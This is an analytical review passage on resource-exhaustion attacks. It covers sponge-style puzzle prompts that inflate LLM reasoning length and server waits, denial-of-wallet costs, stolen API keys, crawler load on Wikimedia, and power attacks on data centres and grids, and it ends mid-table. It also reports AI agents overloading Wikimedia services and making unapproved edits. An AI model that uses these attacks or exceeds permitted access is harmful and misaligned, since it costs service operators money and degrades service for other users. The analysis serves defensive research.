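According to the abstract, the attack makes the wait 75 to 742 times as long. Those two figures are for the plain-text version on Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, relative to no attack. The increase was 68-fold on the third model and about 800-fold on Gemma3-12B for the version with ExtendAttack, both outside that range.

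The introduction gives a different figure, a slowdown of 20 to 280 times "compared to the existing attacks". None of the paper's tables contains this range. Dividing the waits in the table above gives ratios from 0.4 to about 800, depending on the model and the attacks compared. The lowest is for DeepSeek-R1, where ExtendAttack alone delayed users more than twice as long as the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze.

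The averages also don't show how unevenly the delay fell on users. On Qwen3-8B, the plain-text attack produced an average wait of 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more and accounted for over a third of the total waiting time. On Gemma3-12B, the average wait was 98 seconds and the slowest 1% waited at least 168 seconds, so long waits were normal.

The results for the older attacks weaken the paper's claim that such attacks are largely ineffective against modern servers. LoopLLM added at most 5.7% to the wait in the first experiment, but here it made the wait on the same model 12 times as long. ExtendAttack made it more than 150 times as long on DeepSeek-R1. But Engorgio caused no interruptions and hardly changed the wait. Both experiments used continuous batching, so the protection in the first must have depended on spare memory as well.

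The older attacks did even better on SGLang, another serving program. With Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM delayed users by an average of 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. SGLang reserves memory for up to 4,096 tokens that each request may still generate, so it can stop admitting requests while some of that memory is still empty.

### A simulated server without batching

Liu and colleagues modelled a server with eight A100 GPUs. Each request used all eight, and the server took requests in order of arrival. The paper doesn't mention batching. The ordinary traffic consisted of 100 short factual questions, and the researchers replaced up to 10% of them with their puzzles. They also varied the maximum length of a response. With 10% hostile traffic, they found:

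| Maximum response (tokens) | Hostile share of computing time | Ordinary requests per minute, no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 27.4% | 9.65 → 6.90 |
| 8,192 | 43.0% | 8.69 → 5.73 |
| 16,384 | 57.2% | 7.89 → 4.36 |
| 32,768 | 64.3% | 8.52 → 4.28 |

The hostile share follows from how long each kind of request runs. If a hostile request takes $r$ times as long as an ordinary one, its share of the computing time is

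$$\frac{0.1r}{0.1r + 0.9}$$

With $r = 16.2$ this gives 64.3%. In the same team's tests on ten models, the puzzles also produced 16.2 times as many tokens as short factual questions, so the simulation's main result mostly follows from the token counts. The result also depends on what ordinary users ask. If they had asked everyday reasoning questions, for which the ratio was 4.4, the puzzles would have taken about 33% of the time. If they had asked competition maths problems, the puzzles would have taken about 15%.

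The simulation reports a 50% fall in throughput, which is harder to explain. A server that handles one request at a time and loses 64.3% of its time should serve about 64% fewer ordinary requests, or roughly three a minute. Part of the reason for the difference may be that the paper describes the set-up in two ways, once with each request using all eight GPUs and once as a pool of eight workers.

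Users can also face long waits on a server that keeps up with demand. At 10% hostile traffic and the highest limit, this server could still handle about four ordinary requests a minute. If fewer arrived, it would eventually answer all of them, but some users would have to wait for a long puzzle to finish.

### How full the server already is

The two papers are compatible because Wang and colleagues' proposition does not cover the server in the simulation. A server that handles one request at a time has $B = 1$, so the stability condition becomes $\rho < 0$, which no server can meet. If the simulated server was instead a pool of eight workers with a constant queue, the condition still fails, because the load is above the limit of seven-eighths.

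Commercial services batch requests, so Wang and colleagues' experiments are closer to practice. But batching doesn't remove the extra work that the simulation counts. Take a server with 16 places, where ordinary traffic keeps four busy on average. If a tenth of the requests now run 16.2 times as long, the average number of busy places becomes

$$4 \times (0.9 + 0.1 \times 16.2) \approx 10$$

The server still has room for everyone, and hardly anyone waits. If ordinary traffic had kept eight places busy, the same change would require about 20, and the queue would keep growing until the attack ended. This happens when the server is normally more than about 40% full, assuming that memory doesn't run out first and that each token takes the same time regardless of the load.

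Load varies over the day, and an attacker can choose a busy hour. In simulations using recorded traffic patterns, Wang and colleagues found that their attack cost up to 40% less at busy times because ordinary users had already filled part of the cache. They also observed a production service that ran a 235-billion-parameter model, but did not attack it. Its cache was never more than 63% full during their measurements, though this is weak evidence about other services.

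More memory raises the threshold. Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced the delay from an attack of fixed strength, and with eight GPUs the attack stopped working. A limit on response length also helps, as the simulation shows. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens, Fill and Squeeze didn't lengthen the average wait for a first token (127 milliseconds under attack and 144 without). Each later token still took about 68% longer, and the server interrupted requests 27 times. The researchers credit the model's resilience mainly to the limit, but their attack's longest responses typically had 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which is within that limit, so Llama's tendency to stop early, which they also mention, may have mattered more.

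Later work in 2026 supports the view that the queue and the cache are the weak points, although it doesn't repeat either experiment. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) report in *Token Latency Fairness* that one customer with heavy demand can make another wait more than 60 times as long for a first token on SGLang as under their own scheduler. Their scheduler kept the wait to 3.2 seconds, so the wait on SGLang was about three and a half minutes. The time between tokens rose only 1.8-fold. The heavy customer sent requests more often and asked for longer responses, so part of the effect is what an ordinary flood of requests would cause.

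Bali and colleagues trace the delays to two causes. The server processes new prompts first, in order of arrival, and the heavy customer's cached text displaces other customers' text. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) treats filling a shared cache as an attack in itself. The attacker sends many different prompts, which the server stores for reuse, so the attack doesn't require long responses.

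### Delay and electricity

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured energy, and delay is a poor substitute for it. A hostile response that runs in an otherwise empty slot on the server may not delay anyone, but the GPU still has to generate every token. At Chung and colleagues' rates of about 0.15 joules per token in conversation and 0.31 in long reasoning, one of the 18,759-token responses would use roughly 2,800 to 5,800 joules, compared with about 175 for a typical answer to a short factual question. The extra electricity may be somewhat less, because the GPU draws static power whether or not the slot is occupied.

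A long delay can also involve little extra electricity. When a full cache blocks the queue, new requests have to wait, but the GPU may be doing no more work than before. Interruptions do waste energy, since the server processes the same text again. But Wang and colleagues counted only how often interruptions happened, not how many tokens the server reprocessed, so their results can't be converted into joules.

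The waste is easiest to overlook on a server with spare capacity, because it doesn't noticeably delay other users. An operator who monitors only waiting times could pay for responses triggered by an attacker for months without realizing it.

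## Stolen access, runaway bills and heavy scraping in practice

An attack can increase a bill even if nobody notices longer waiting times. Who pays depends on how the provider sells the service.

### Who pays

Many people use language models through a subscription such as ChatGPT Plus, which charges the same monthly fee whatever their requests cost to process. The provider therefore bears nearly all the cost of an unusually long response, as Liu and colleagues point out. The attackers in their scenario use ordinary subscriptions or free trials. They open several accounts, presumably because most plans limit the number of requests.

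The same paper cites a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that users' politeness to ChatGPT was costing the company "tens of millions of dollars". The remark is weak evidence for the amount, but it illustrates how waste can arise without an attacker when subscribers pay nothing more to send an extra message saying thank you.

Businesses that build a product on another company's model usually pay per token. An attacker who uses their own account pays for the attack, and the provider earns its normal price. To make someone else pay, the attacker has to run up tokens on that person's or business's account. They could do this by using a free chatbot that a business offers to the public, planting a decoy in a document that its application reads, or stealing its key, the secret string of characters that identifies the account to the provider.

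An organization that runs a model on its own machines has already paid for the hardware, so an extra response adds only to its electricity bill and may delay other work. If an organization rents machines by the hour and its software adds more when demand rises, extra responses also increase the rent.

A denial-of-wallet attack aims to run up the victim's bill rather than take the service down. When a service adds machines automatically, an attack that would have slowed it can make it more expensive to run instead. A fixed spending limit turns an attack on the bill into an outage, because the service stops for everyone once the attacker has used up the budget.

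Suppose a shop runs a free chatbot on GPT-5.5 Pro at the prices listed in *OverThink*, $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. An attacker sends it one of Liu and colleagues' longer puzzles, with 181 tokens in the prompt and 18,759 in the response. In dollars, the shop pays

$$181 \times \frac{60}{10^6} + 18{,}759 \times \frac{270}{10^6} \approx 0.011 + 5.065 = 5.076$$

A short factual question with a prompt of the same length and a response of 1,158 tokens would cost about 32 cents. At a thousand requests a day, the shop would pay about $5,076 for puzzles or $324 for factual questions, while the attacker would pay nothing.

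The real figure could be much lower, because the 18,759 tokens are an average over ten models that didn't include GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5 generated only 6,783 tokens on the same puzzles, which would cost $1.84. A shop would probably also choose a cheaper model. A sincere visitor who asked for help with a competition maths problem would cost the shop about $3.23.

Very little of this money would pay for electricity. An open model with 32 billion parameters would use an estimated 2,800 to 5,800 joules to generate the long response, which costs less than 0.02 cents at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if GPT-5.5 Pro used a hundred times as much energy, electricity would account for less than two cents of the $5.08. An attack can therefore do serious financial damage with hardly any effect on the environment.

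### The official categories

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes these attacks in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. According to *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the problem occurs when an application lets users run a model excessively and without control. This definition treats the application's missing limits as the fault, so it covers a flood of ordinary requests as well as a single crafted one.

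The category is broad, and three of its seven examples concern copying a model or extracting information about its design, where heavy use is at most a means to an end. OWASP describes denial of wallet as exploiting pay-per-use pricing through a high volume of operations, and lists "resource-intensive queries" separately. An attack like the one on the shop's chatbot would fall under both. OWASP also cites the original paper on sponge examples and an incident at the software company Sourcegraph involving manipulated usage limits.

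MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE now rates each technique by how much evidence there is of its use, on three levels defined in its *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The ratings below come from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

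| Technique | What the attacker does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of AI Service | Floods a service with requests, or sends inputs that need a lot of useless computation | Demonstrated |
| Cost Harvesting | Drives up the victim's costs (general category) | Feasible |
| Excessive Queries | Does so with many ordinary requests | Feasible |
| Resource-Intensive Queries | Does so with fewer but more demanding requests, including sponge examples | Feasible |
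| Agentic Resource Consumption | Pushes an agent into needless tool calls or loops | Feasible |

MITRE added the last three entries in March 2026. Some ratings look cautious. The Azure test slowed down a live commercial translator, and the attack on OpenClaw ran on a complete installation with commercial models, so both could arguably count as demonstrations on realistic systems. "Excessive Queries" has the lowest rating even though sending many ordinary requests takes no research. The ratings therefore reflect the evidence MITRE has accepted rather than how difficult an attack is.

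The related entry "Craft Adversarial Data" covers inputs altered for any purpose, such as fooling a classifier, and its description mentions maximizing energy consumption. The "Realized" rating applies to the entry as a whole, so it doesn't mean that anyone has used such inputs to waste energy.

MITRE distinguishes cost harvesting, which aims to cause the victim a loss, from resource hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's computing resources for their own purposes and the loss is a side effect. The documented thefts of computing are cases of resource hijacking.

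### Stolen keys

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the abuse of generative AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service. According to Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, the group collected customers' login details exposed on public websites, used them to get into the customers' accounts, and sold access to others. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation.

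Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, divided its work. Some members wrote the tools, and others adapted and supplied them, often with several levels of service and payment. Customers then generated images that the services' safeguards should have blocked, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft had named four defendants by February 2025. These are Microsoft's allegations as the plaintiff in a civil case, though it is well placed to know whose keys were used.

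Microsoft replaced 379 compromised keys and notified the customers, according to slides published by NCSL, an association of US state legislatures. Neither of Microsoft's posts gives the number of requests, their cost or who ultimately paid. One email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one resale service had more than 3,500 users and that the group was potentially stealing millions. Microsoft suspected that several of the emails came from group members trying to blame one another, so the email's figures deserve little trust.

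In a similar case, the security company Sysdig found attackers using stolen credentials to reach language models on cloud services. According to PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jacking*, an unofficial copy of an ATLAS case record, the attackers checked which models each account could use and set up an intermediary server to give other criminals access. The record classes this as an incident, not a research exercise.

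In both cases the attackers wanted the output, and the victim's cost was a side effect. They didn't need to craft inputs that take more computation, because ordinary requests on a stolen key were already free to them. A monitor that looks for unusually long responses would miss this theft, but the account's owner would see it in the total number of requests. The closest laboratory example is LeechHijack, which steals computation from agents.

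### Stolen machines

Thieves can also take over the computer itself. In cryptojacking, they install software that mines cryptocurrency on someone else's machine without permission. In the most common form of mining, a computer tries one number after another until a hash function gives a result that meets a set condition, which earns the miner some coins. The machine's owner pays for the electricity while the thief keeps the coins, so the thief can profit even if the coins are worth less than the electricity.

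Here the extra energy comes from both activity and time, because mining can keep a processor fully busy day and night. Suppose it raises a server's power by 200 watts. In one day this uses

$$200 \text{ W} \times 86{,}400 \text{ s} \approx 17.3 \text{ million joules}$$

or 4.8 kilowatt-hours, as much as 3,000 to 6,000 of the long responses in the shop example. Over a year it comes to about 1,750 kilowatt-hours. An attacker who wanted to waste energy and already controlled the machine would therefore have little use for sponge examples. But for the thief the energy use is again a side effect, and even a drawback, since a hot, slow machine may lead its owner to look for the cause.

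### Crawlers on public websites

Some of the best public figures on excess load are about web crawling, which involves no break-in. Crawlers are programs that visit web pages automatically and copy their contents, and AI companies and others use them to collect training data. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has published measurements of their effect on its servers.

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from Wikimedia sites grew by 50% between January 2024 and spring 2025. Most of the growth came from crawlers. Bots generated at least 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve, though they accounted for only about 35% of page views.

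The difference comes from a shortcut. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres around the world, so a reader who opens a popular article usually gets it from nearby. If nobody has asked for a page in a while, the request has to travel to a core data centre, which takes more resources. Human readers tend to want the same pages as one another. Crawlers go through everything, including pages that hardly anyone reads, and therefore miss the stored copies much more often. If the two percentages count comparable requests, a bot's page view was about

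$$\frac{65/35}{35/65} \approx 3.4$$

times as likely as a human's to be expensive.

Neural networks with shortcuts have the same weakness, but here no one had to search for the resource-heavy requests, because a program that visits every page makes them anyway. Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* describes how editors can also defeat the shortcut by accident. They keep updating an article during a major event, so the stored copies go out of date just when most people want to read it.

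Crawlers also use up capacity that sites need for sudden peaks. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 presidential debate, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full and pages loaded more slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues say the surge shouldn't have caused problems, and blame crawlers for raising the normal level of traffic. As with language-model servers, the harm to other users depended on how much spare capacity was left.

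Some of this load is waste. According to Petrillo and Müller, who both work for Wikimedia, several teams at a large company may download the same data without knowing about one another. They also say that some crawlers ignore the site's instructions, get around its limits on request rates or disguise their identity. But when The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, reprinted the 2025 article, a member of the newspaper's team argued that Wikimedia was partly to blame because it had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to request them one by one. Müller replied that crawlers also collected material that was available in bulk or through Wikimedia's paid service.

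By March 2026, Wikimedia was blocking or slowing about a quarter of all automated requests, up to billions a day, because they came from crawlers that broke its rules. The Wikimedia Foundation expects this share to grow as detection improves (*Quo Vadis, Crawlers?*, 2026). Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in an interview quoted in Daily Dot's *It's really not fair* that AI bots were costing "a lot of money", which donors cover. He didn't give an amount, and Wikimedia's figures cover bandwidth and requests, not electricity. The crawler operators wanted the content, so the cost to Wikimedia was a side effect here too.

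### Agents that overload other people's services

In October 2026, Wikimedia reported a newer source of load on its sites, activity that it attributed to AI agents from OpenAI. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), the agents crawled millions of pages and sent millions of automated requests to interfaces meant for software. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search Wikimedia's database of structured facts.

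Wikimedia thinks this activity may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May. The headline of Europa Press' *Wikimedia denuncia actividad no autorizada de agentes de OpenAI* (2026) includes a service interruption in the agents' unauthorized activity, a stronger claim than InternetUA reports. It is plausible that the weak point was the query service rather than the ordinary pages, because a database query can take far more work than fetching a stored page, so fewer queries can do more damage.

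The agents also made a few edits, mostly on test pages, without the approval that Wikimedia requires for bots, and tried to use a public note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites. None of this suggests that they were trying to run up Wikimedia's costs. Their requests were apparently a by-product of gathering information for other tasks. In the laboratory attacks on agents, an outsider makes the agent waste its owner's money. Here the agents' owner paid for the model's computation, while Wikimedia, which had no part in the work, paid for the servers that answered the agents' requests.

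### Why sponge attacks are hard to find in the record

MITRE's "Feasible" rating means that it doesn't class sponge-example attacks as having occurred in a real incident. The Azure test comes closest, but it was a research experiment. All the incidents described above involved either theft or heavy use.

The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that no such attacks have occurred. An operator would have to recognize an attack before reporting it, and in one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a combined check of prompts and responses missed 98.4% of their puzzles. An operator who did recognize an attack would have little reason to disclose it, since doing so could worry customers and show other attackers that the method works. Researchers have not supplied the missing cases either. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* notes that most studies need access to the model's internals,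 which makes commercial services difficult to examine.

But there is also good reason to expect few such attacks. Stolen keys and mined coins bring in money, whereas someone who only raises a victim's costs gains nothing directly. The likely attackers are therefore people with another motive, such as a grudge, business rivalry or a plan to demand payment for stopping. Even they may not need optimized inputs, because a simple program can instead send thousands of hard but ordinary questions, which would look like heavy use in the operator's records.

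Small attacks could easily go unreported for these reasons. An attack that took a major service offline would be harder to hide, so the lack of reported cases is stronger evidence that large attacks haven't happened than that small ones haven't.

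## Attacks on the power supply of data centres

An attack on a data centre's power supply can take a service offline with hardly any extra electricity, because a circuit breaker reacts to how much power the machines draw at a given moment, regardless of how much energy they have used that day.

Suppose an attacker makes a group of servers draw an extra 50 kilowatts for two minutes. The extra energy is

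$$50 \text{ kW} \times \frac{2}{60} \text{ h} \approx 1.7 \text{ kWh}$$

which costs about 17 cents at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Spread over a whole day, the same energy would add only 70 watts, and no breaker would react. Within two minutes, it could cut off the whole group if the supply had much less than 50 kilowatts to spare.

### Why the supply is smaller than the possible demand

Many operators install less supply capacity than their servers could draw all at once, a practice known as power oversubscription. This saves a lot of money, since capacity costs $10 million to $20 million per megawatt according to *Dynamo*, a paper on Facebook's power management.

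Data centres can usually install more servers than their power supply could support at full load, because servers seldom peak at once. *Power Attack* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2014) cites a Google study in which individual racks (cabinets of servers) reached up to 96% of their rated power, while the data centre as a whole reached only 72%. Google's researchers concluded that 38% more servers would fit, roughly the increase that would raise the data centre's peak from 72% to 100%.

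Take a made-up group of 25 racks behind a breaker with a limit of 100 kilowatts. Each rack can draw up to 5 kilowatts.

| Situation | Power per rack | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 3 kW | 75 kW |
| Busy hour | 3.6 kW | 90 kW |
| All racks at their peak | 5 kW | 125 kW |

An attacker would have to push 13 racks to their peak to exceed the limit in a normal hour, but only eight in a busy hour. Breakers tolerate a short overload, but research cited by Xu and colleagues suggests that two minutes at 25% over the limit can trip one.

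More efficient servers can make this worse. As with the shortcuts in neural networks, the danger comes from planning around the lower average. In an example from the same paper, a rack has a limit of 2,000 watts and each server draws 200 watts at its peak. If a lightly used server draws 160 watts, the operator can fit 12 in the rack. If a more efficient design draws 40 watts under the same load, the operator may fit 50. With every server at its peak, the first rack would draw 2,400 watts and the second 10,000.

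### Tests on shared servers

Xu and colleagues considered an outside customer who has no special privileges but can open many accounts and roughly work out which machines share a breaker. They used their own machines to test what such a customer could do.

A customer who rents whole servers controls what runs on them and can therefore raise their power use. In one experiment, changing a single setting of a numerical benchmark raised a server's power from under 150 watts to nearly 190. Processor and memory use stayed the same, so software that balances load by those measures would not have detected the change. In a test on a group of four servers, total power rose by more than 30%, though part of the increase came from giving lightly loaded machines more work.

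In the test with virtual machines, which let several customers share one physical server, the attack raised the server's power from about 180 watts to more than 230, with peaks of 245. The third test used an online shop, which an attacker can reach only through web requests. Requests for random items often could not be answered from the server's stored copies, and they raised its power by over 15% compared with requests from the same number of ordinary visitors. The full attack raised the server's power by 30 to 40%, but some of that increase came from extra traffic, because the attack added 2,000 hostile visitors to 4,000 ordinary ones.

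During the experiments, a real breaker tripped and cut power to the server room. The breaker supplied 16 servers, and the researchers controlled only four of them. They call the trip an accident in the body of the paper but attribute it to the attack in the conclusion. The incident shows that an ordinary benchmark can help overload a crowded circuit, but the researchers did not intend to trip the breaker and don't report what the other 12 servers were doing.

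Xu and colleagues demonstrated the outage of a whole data centre only in simulation. They used workload records from a Google site and assumed that an attacker could reach all 139,200 servers and raise power by 30%. The main breaker tripped after 27 minutes at busy times, after about three hours at ordinary times, and not at all at quiet times. The set-up is inconsistent, because the servers would draw 33 megawatts at their listed peak of 240 watts each, but the main breaker had a limit of one megawatt. The simulation illustrates why timing matters, but it is poor evidence that the Google site was vulnerable.

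Experts told the trade publication DatacenterDynamics that such an attack was possible only where the operator had no policy-based power capping, which slows servers down when they approach a limit. Xu and colleagues had argued that capping could be too slow, because one system they examined might take more than two minutes to react. The experts' objection is strong for a slow attack like the simulated one, but weaker if the overload trips the breaker before the cap takes effect.

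Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) argue in *Power Attack Defense* that oversubscription strains backup batteries and leaves little reserve for emergencies. In *Ohm’s Law in Data Centers*, Islam and Ren (2018) studied colocation sites, where several customers house their own servers on one power system. When the other customers draw more current, the voltage on the shared wiring drops slightly, so a customer who measures it can infer when the others are busy. In the example above, that knowledge reduces the number of racks needed from 13 to eight.

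### Why AI training makes power swing

Companies train large AI models on thousands of GPUs that work in step. In each round, every GPU processes its share of the data, and then the GPUs exchange results before starting the next round. During the exchange they do little computing. According to *EasyRider (2026)*, a paper on smoothing hardware, the power of an Nvidia H100 then drops by about 80% within milliseconds. If 50,000 such GPUs each draw 700 watts when busy, the total drop is

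$$50{,}000 \times 700 \text{ W} \times 0.8 = 28 \text{ MW}$$

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters (2026)* cites measurements in which the swings in power repeated at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. Hourly figures don't show these swings because a training site's average power is fairly steady.

In 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia jointly described this problem and proposed changing the software, smoothing the power draw in the GPU itself and storing energy in the racks (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026, *Bit2Watt*). Their scientists warned that the swings could "cause physical damage" to grid equipment (E&E News, *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*).

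Software smoothing fills the pauses with extra work. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster (2026)* describes a program that draws up to 800 watts, presumably per GPU, and removed the power pulses caused by training. This wastes energy. For example, a GPU that draws 1,000 watts for 1.5 seconds and 200 watts for the next half-second uses 1,600 joules. Holding it at 1,000 watts throughout would use 2,000 joules, or 25% more. Storage avoids most of this waste by charging during the pauses and supplying power during the peaks. With *EasyRider*'s design, the rack's power still drops suddenly, but the power drawn from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds.

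### Swings and sudden disconnections on the grid

The grid has to keep supply and demand in balance, so a sudden fall in demand can be as disruptive as a rise. EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that data centres have equipment that switches them to backup power to protect them from brief voltage or frequency disturbances. If a large site does this, the grid loses a large amount of demand within seconds, while it is already disturbed.

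Utility Dive reports that large computing loads have disconnected unexpectedly from the grids of eastern North America and Texas since 2022. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's main power grids, issued recommendations in September 2025. In a draft of a later alert, NERC (2026) wrote that planning studies had not predicted these losses of load.

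NERC issued that alert on 4 May 2026 at Level 3, a step above the previous year's recommendations. It set out seven "Essential Actions" for grid companies, including better models of how large computing loads behave. Companies had to answer 33 questions about these actions by 3 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says companies "must implement" the actions, while Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* calls them voluntary. NERC also proposed to bring large computing loads themselves under its mandatory standards.

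The July update also mentions "significant oscillations" that NERC had observed. They develop within seconds and leave operators little time to respond. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads (2025)* cites monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations at about one cycle per second. NERC treats all of this as a reliability problem and describes the load reductions as "customer-initiated". None of these events is evidence of an attack.

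### Rented machines used against the grid

In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a customer could cause such swings on purpose by renting many machines and making their power use rise and fall together. They modelled a data centre that rents machines to many customers. When all the training ran in step, the centre's demand swung by 58% of its average. When many small jobs ran at different rhythms, the swing was only 12%, because the jobs largely cancelled out. But it reached 29% when three large jobs with similar rhythms made up 40% of demand, even though nobody had coordinated them.

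With permission, the researchers also made several nodes of a leading supercomputer raise and lower their load in step. In a laboratory about a kilometre away, on the same substation, the voltage rose and fell by 0.2 volts, which is less than 0.1% on a 230-volt supply. The test confirmed that coordinated computing can measurably affect the voltage outside the building, but it caused no reported harm.

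The harmful effects were observed in simulations. In one, large swings pushed the generators' stabilising controls to their limits, where they could no longer damp the oscillation properly. In another, the team connected 20 real servers, with a combined peak of about 9 kilowatts, to a simulated version of Saudi Arabia's grid. They scaled up the servers' power more than 100,000-fold to represent a one-gigawatt data centre and assumed that the attacker controlled all of it. A real attacker would have to rent a large share of a very large site without the operator noticing.

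Ji and colleagues studied much faster changes in power. They measured these on six GPU models, but simulated the effect of 1,000 GPUs on a small local grid that drew 90% of its power from solar panels and similar sources. In the simulation, nearly half of the current became distorted, and oscillations grew instead of dying out. They assumed that every GPU changed its power at the same moment. As printed, their formula also gives the GPUs a total power as low as minus 150 kilowatts in each cycle, which would mean that the GPUs were supplying electricity. Alexakis and colleagues argue that a data centre's power equipment largely absorbs such fast changes before they reach the wider grid.

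Neither Xu and colleagues nor Alexakis and colleagues cite a real case in which an attacker used computing workloads to trip a data centre's breaker or destabilise a grid.

### Requests alone

Someone who can only send requests to an AI service has much less control than someone who rents its machines. The service decides which GPU handles each request and when. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids (2026)* notes that nobody knows how much energy a request will use until the model finishes its response.

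Long responses mainly make a GPU run for longer, and in one DRAINCODE test the GPU's average power draw fell slightly. Sending many requests at once could raise the power draw of idle GPUs, but only until they were fully busy.

In ordinary use, requests arrive independently, so their peaks and pauses tend to average out. Relative to its size, the total of 100 identical, independent loads varies a tenth as much as a single load, and the total of 10,000 varies a hundredth as much. Alexakis and colleagues therefore treat such traffic as a nearly constant load. They didn't test an attacker who coordinates many requests, so that they are no longer independent.

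The closest study is by Yu, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks*. They simulated an AI data centre on a small grid with solar panels and batteries. Their measure of stability is negative when disturbances die out and positive when they grow:

| Attack | Measure of stability |
|---|---|
| Hostile requests only | −1.32 |
| Tampering with the solar equipment only | −0.34 |
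| Both together | +0.73 |

Requests alone did not destabilise this grid. Destabilising it took a combined attack that required breaking into the controls of the solar equipment, which is a serious breach in itself.

This result assumes that hostile requests could change the data centre's power use by at most 15%. Yu and colleagues did not measure this figure, and their own illustrative calculations give increases of 21 to 53%. The simulation therefore doesn't rule out that a larger swing could cause instability without any tampering. But the higher figures are also estimates, based partly on the number of tokens in another team's attack. Xu and colleagues found in hardware tests that web requests raised the power use of a single server, but neither team measured a harmful swing across a whole data centre.

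## How much energy and carbon such attacks could waste

Wasting a large amount of energy takes a sustained attack, whereas an attack on a power supply needs a high load at the right moment. The total energy wasted depends on the extra energy used per request and the number of requests. Few papers on these attacks report the extra energy per request in a usable form, and hardly any discuss the number of requests.

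### Tokens, operations and joules

Papers usually report tokens, arithmetic operations or GPU energy use. Very few measure electricity at the wall socket, which is what the operator pays for. Estimating one of these quantities from another can be very inaccurate. In the attack on LLM.int8(), performing 17 times as many 16-bit multiplications raised energy use by only 7%.

Even joules depend on the machine. Shumailov and colleagues' strings for the WMT16 English–German translator multiplied its energy use by similar amounts on three kinds of hardware, but the joules differed widely:

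| Hardware | Ordinary sentence | Sponge example | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chip | 1.4 J | 48.4 J | 36× |
| Graphics card | 6.4 J | 260.2 J | 41× |
| Ordinary processor | 23.3 J | 781.8 J | 34× |

On a sponge example, the processor used 16 times as many joules as the simulated chip, so the joules an attack uses on one machine can be a poor guide to what it would use on another. The factor by which the attack increases energy use can still be fairly reliable.

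A meter on the GPU also misses the rest of the computer. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) measured a small Nvidia board running Gemma 3 12B. While the model was processing an image, the GPU drew 29.7 watts and the CPU 8.1, so a GPU-only reading would have missed about a fifth of their combined power. *TokWatt* (2026) is a database of 132 estimates of AI energy use. Of these, 127 include the GPU or similar chip, 112 include the rest of the server, 94 include the building's overhead, and only one fully includes machines that are switched on but idle.

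Time is also an imperfect substitute for energy. In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*, Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026) lengthened the context given to two small models from 128 to 1,800 tokens. Each new token then took 17 to 18% more energy but hardly any more time. Such measurements can also be rough. For Gemma 2B, the paper reports 2.33 joules per token in one experiment and 3.67 in another, with what appear to be the same settings.

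### From the GPU to carbon emissions

Two multipliers convert GPU energy into the electricity a data centre uses, and a third converts that into emissions:

$$E_{\text{total}} = E_{\text{GPU}} \times s \times \text{PUE}, \qquad \text{CO}_2\text{e} = E_{\text{total}} \times I$$

Here $s$ accounts for the rest of the server. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the whole building's electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and losses in the power supply. $I$ is the carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour.

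*The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026) uses 1.25 for $s$ and 1.2 for the PUE of a very large data centre, so each joule used by the GPU means about 1.5 joules in total. That PUE is below the industry survey average of 1.56 cited in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026), which would raise the multiplier to 1.95. According to Chung and colleagues, 50 to 70% of data-centre power goes to AI chips, which implies a multiplier between 1.4 and 2. The calculations below use 1.5.

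Energy per token is harder to pin down. These are all 2026 figures, some of them calculated here by dividing a total by a number of tokens:

| Model and setting | Joules per generated token | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
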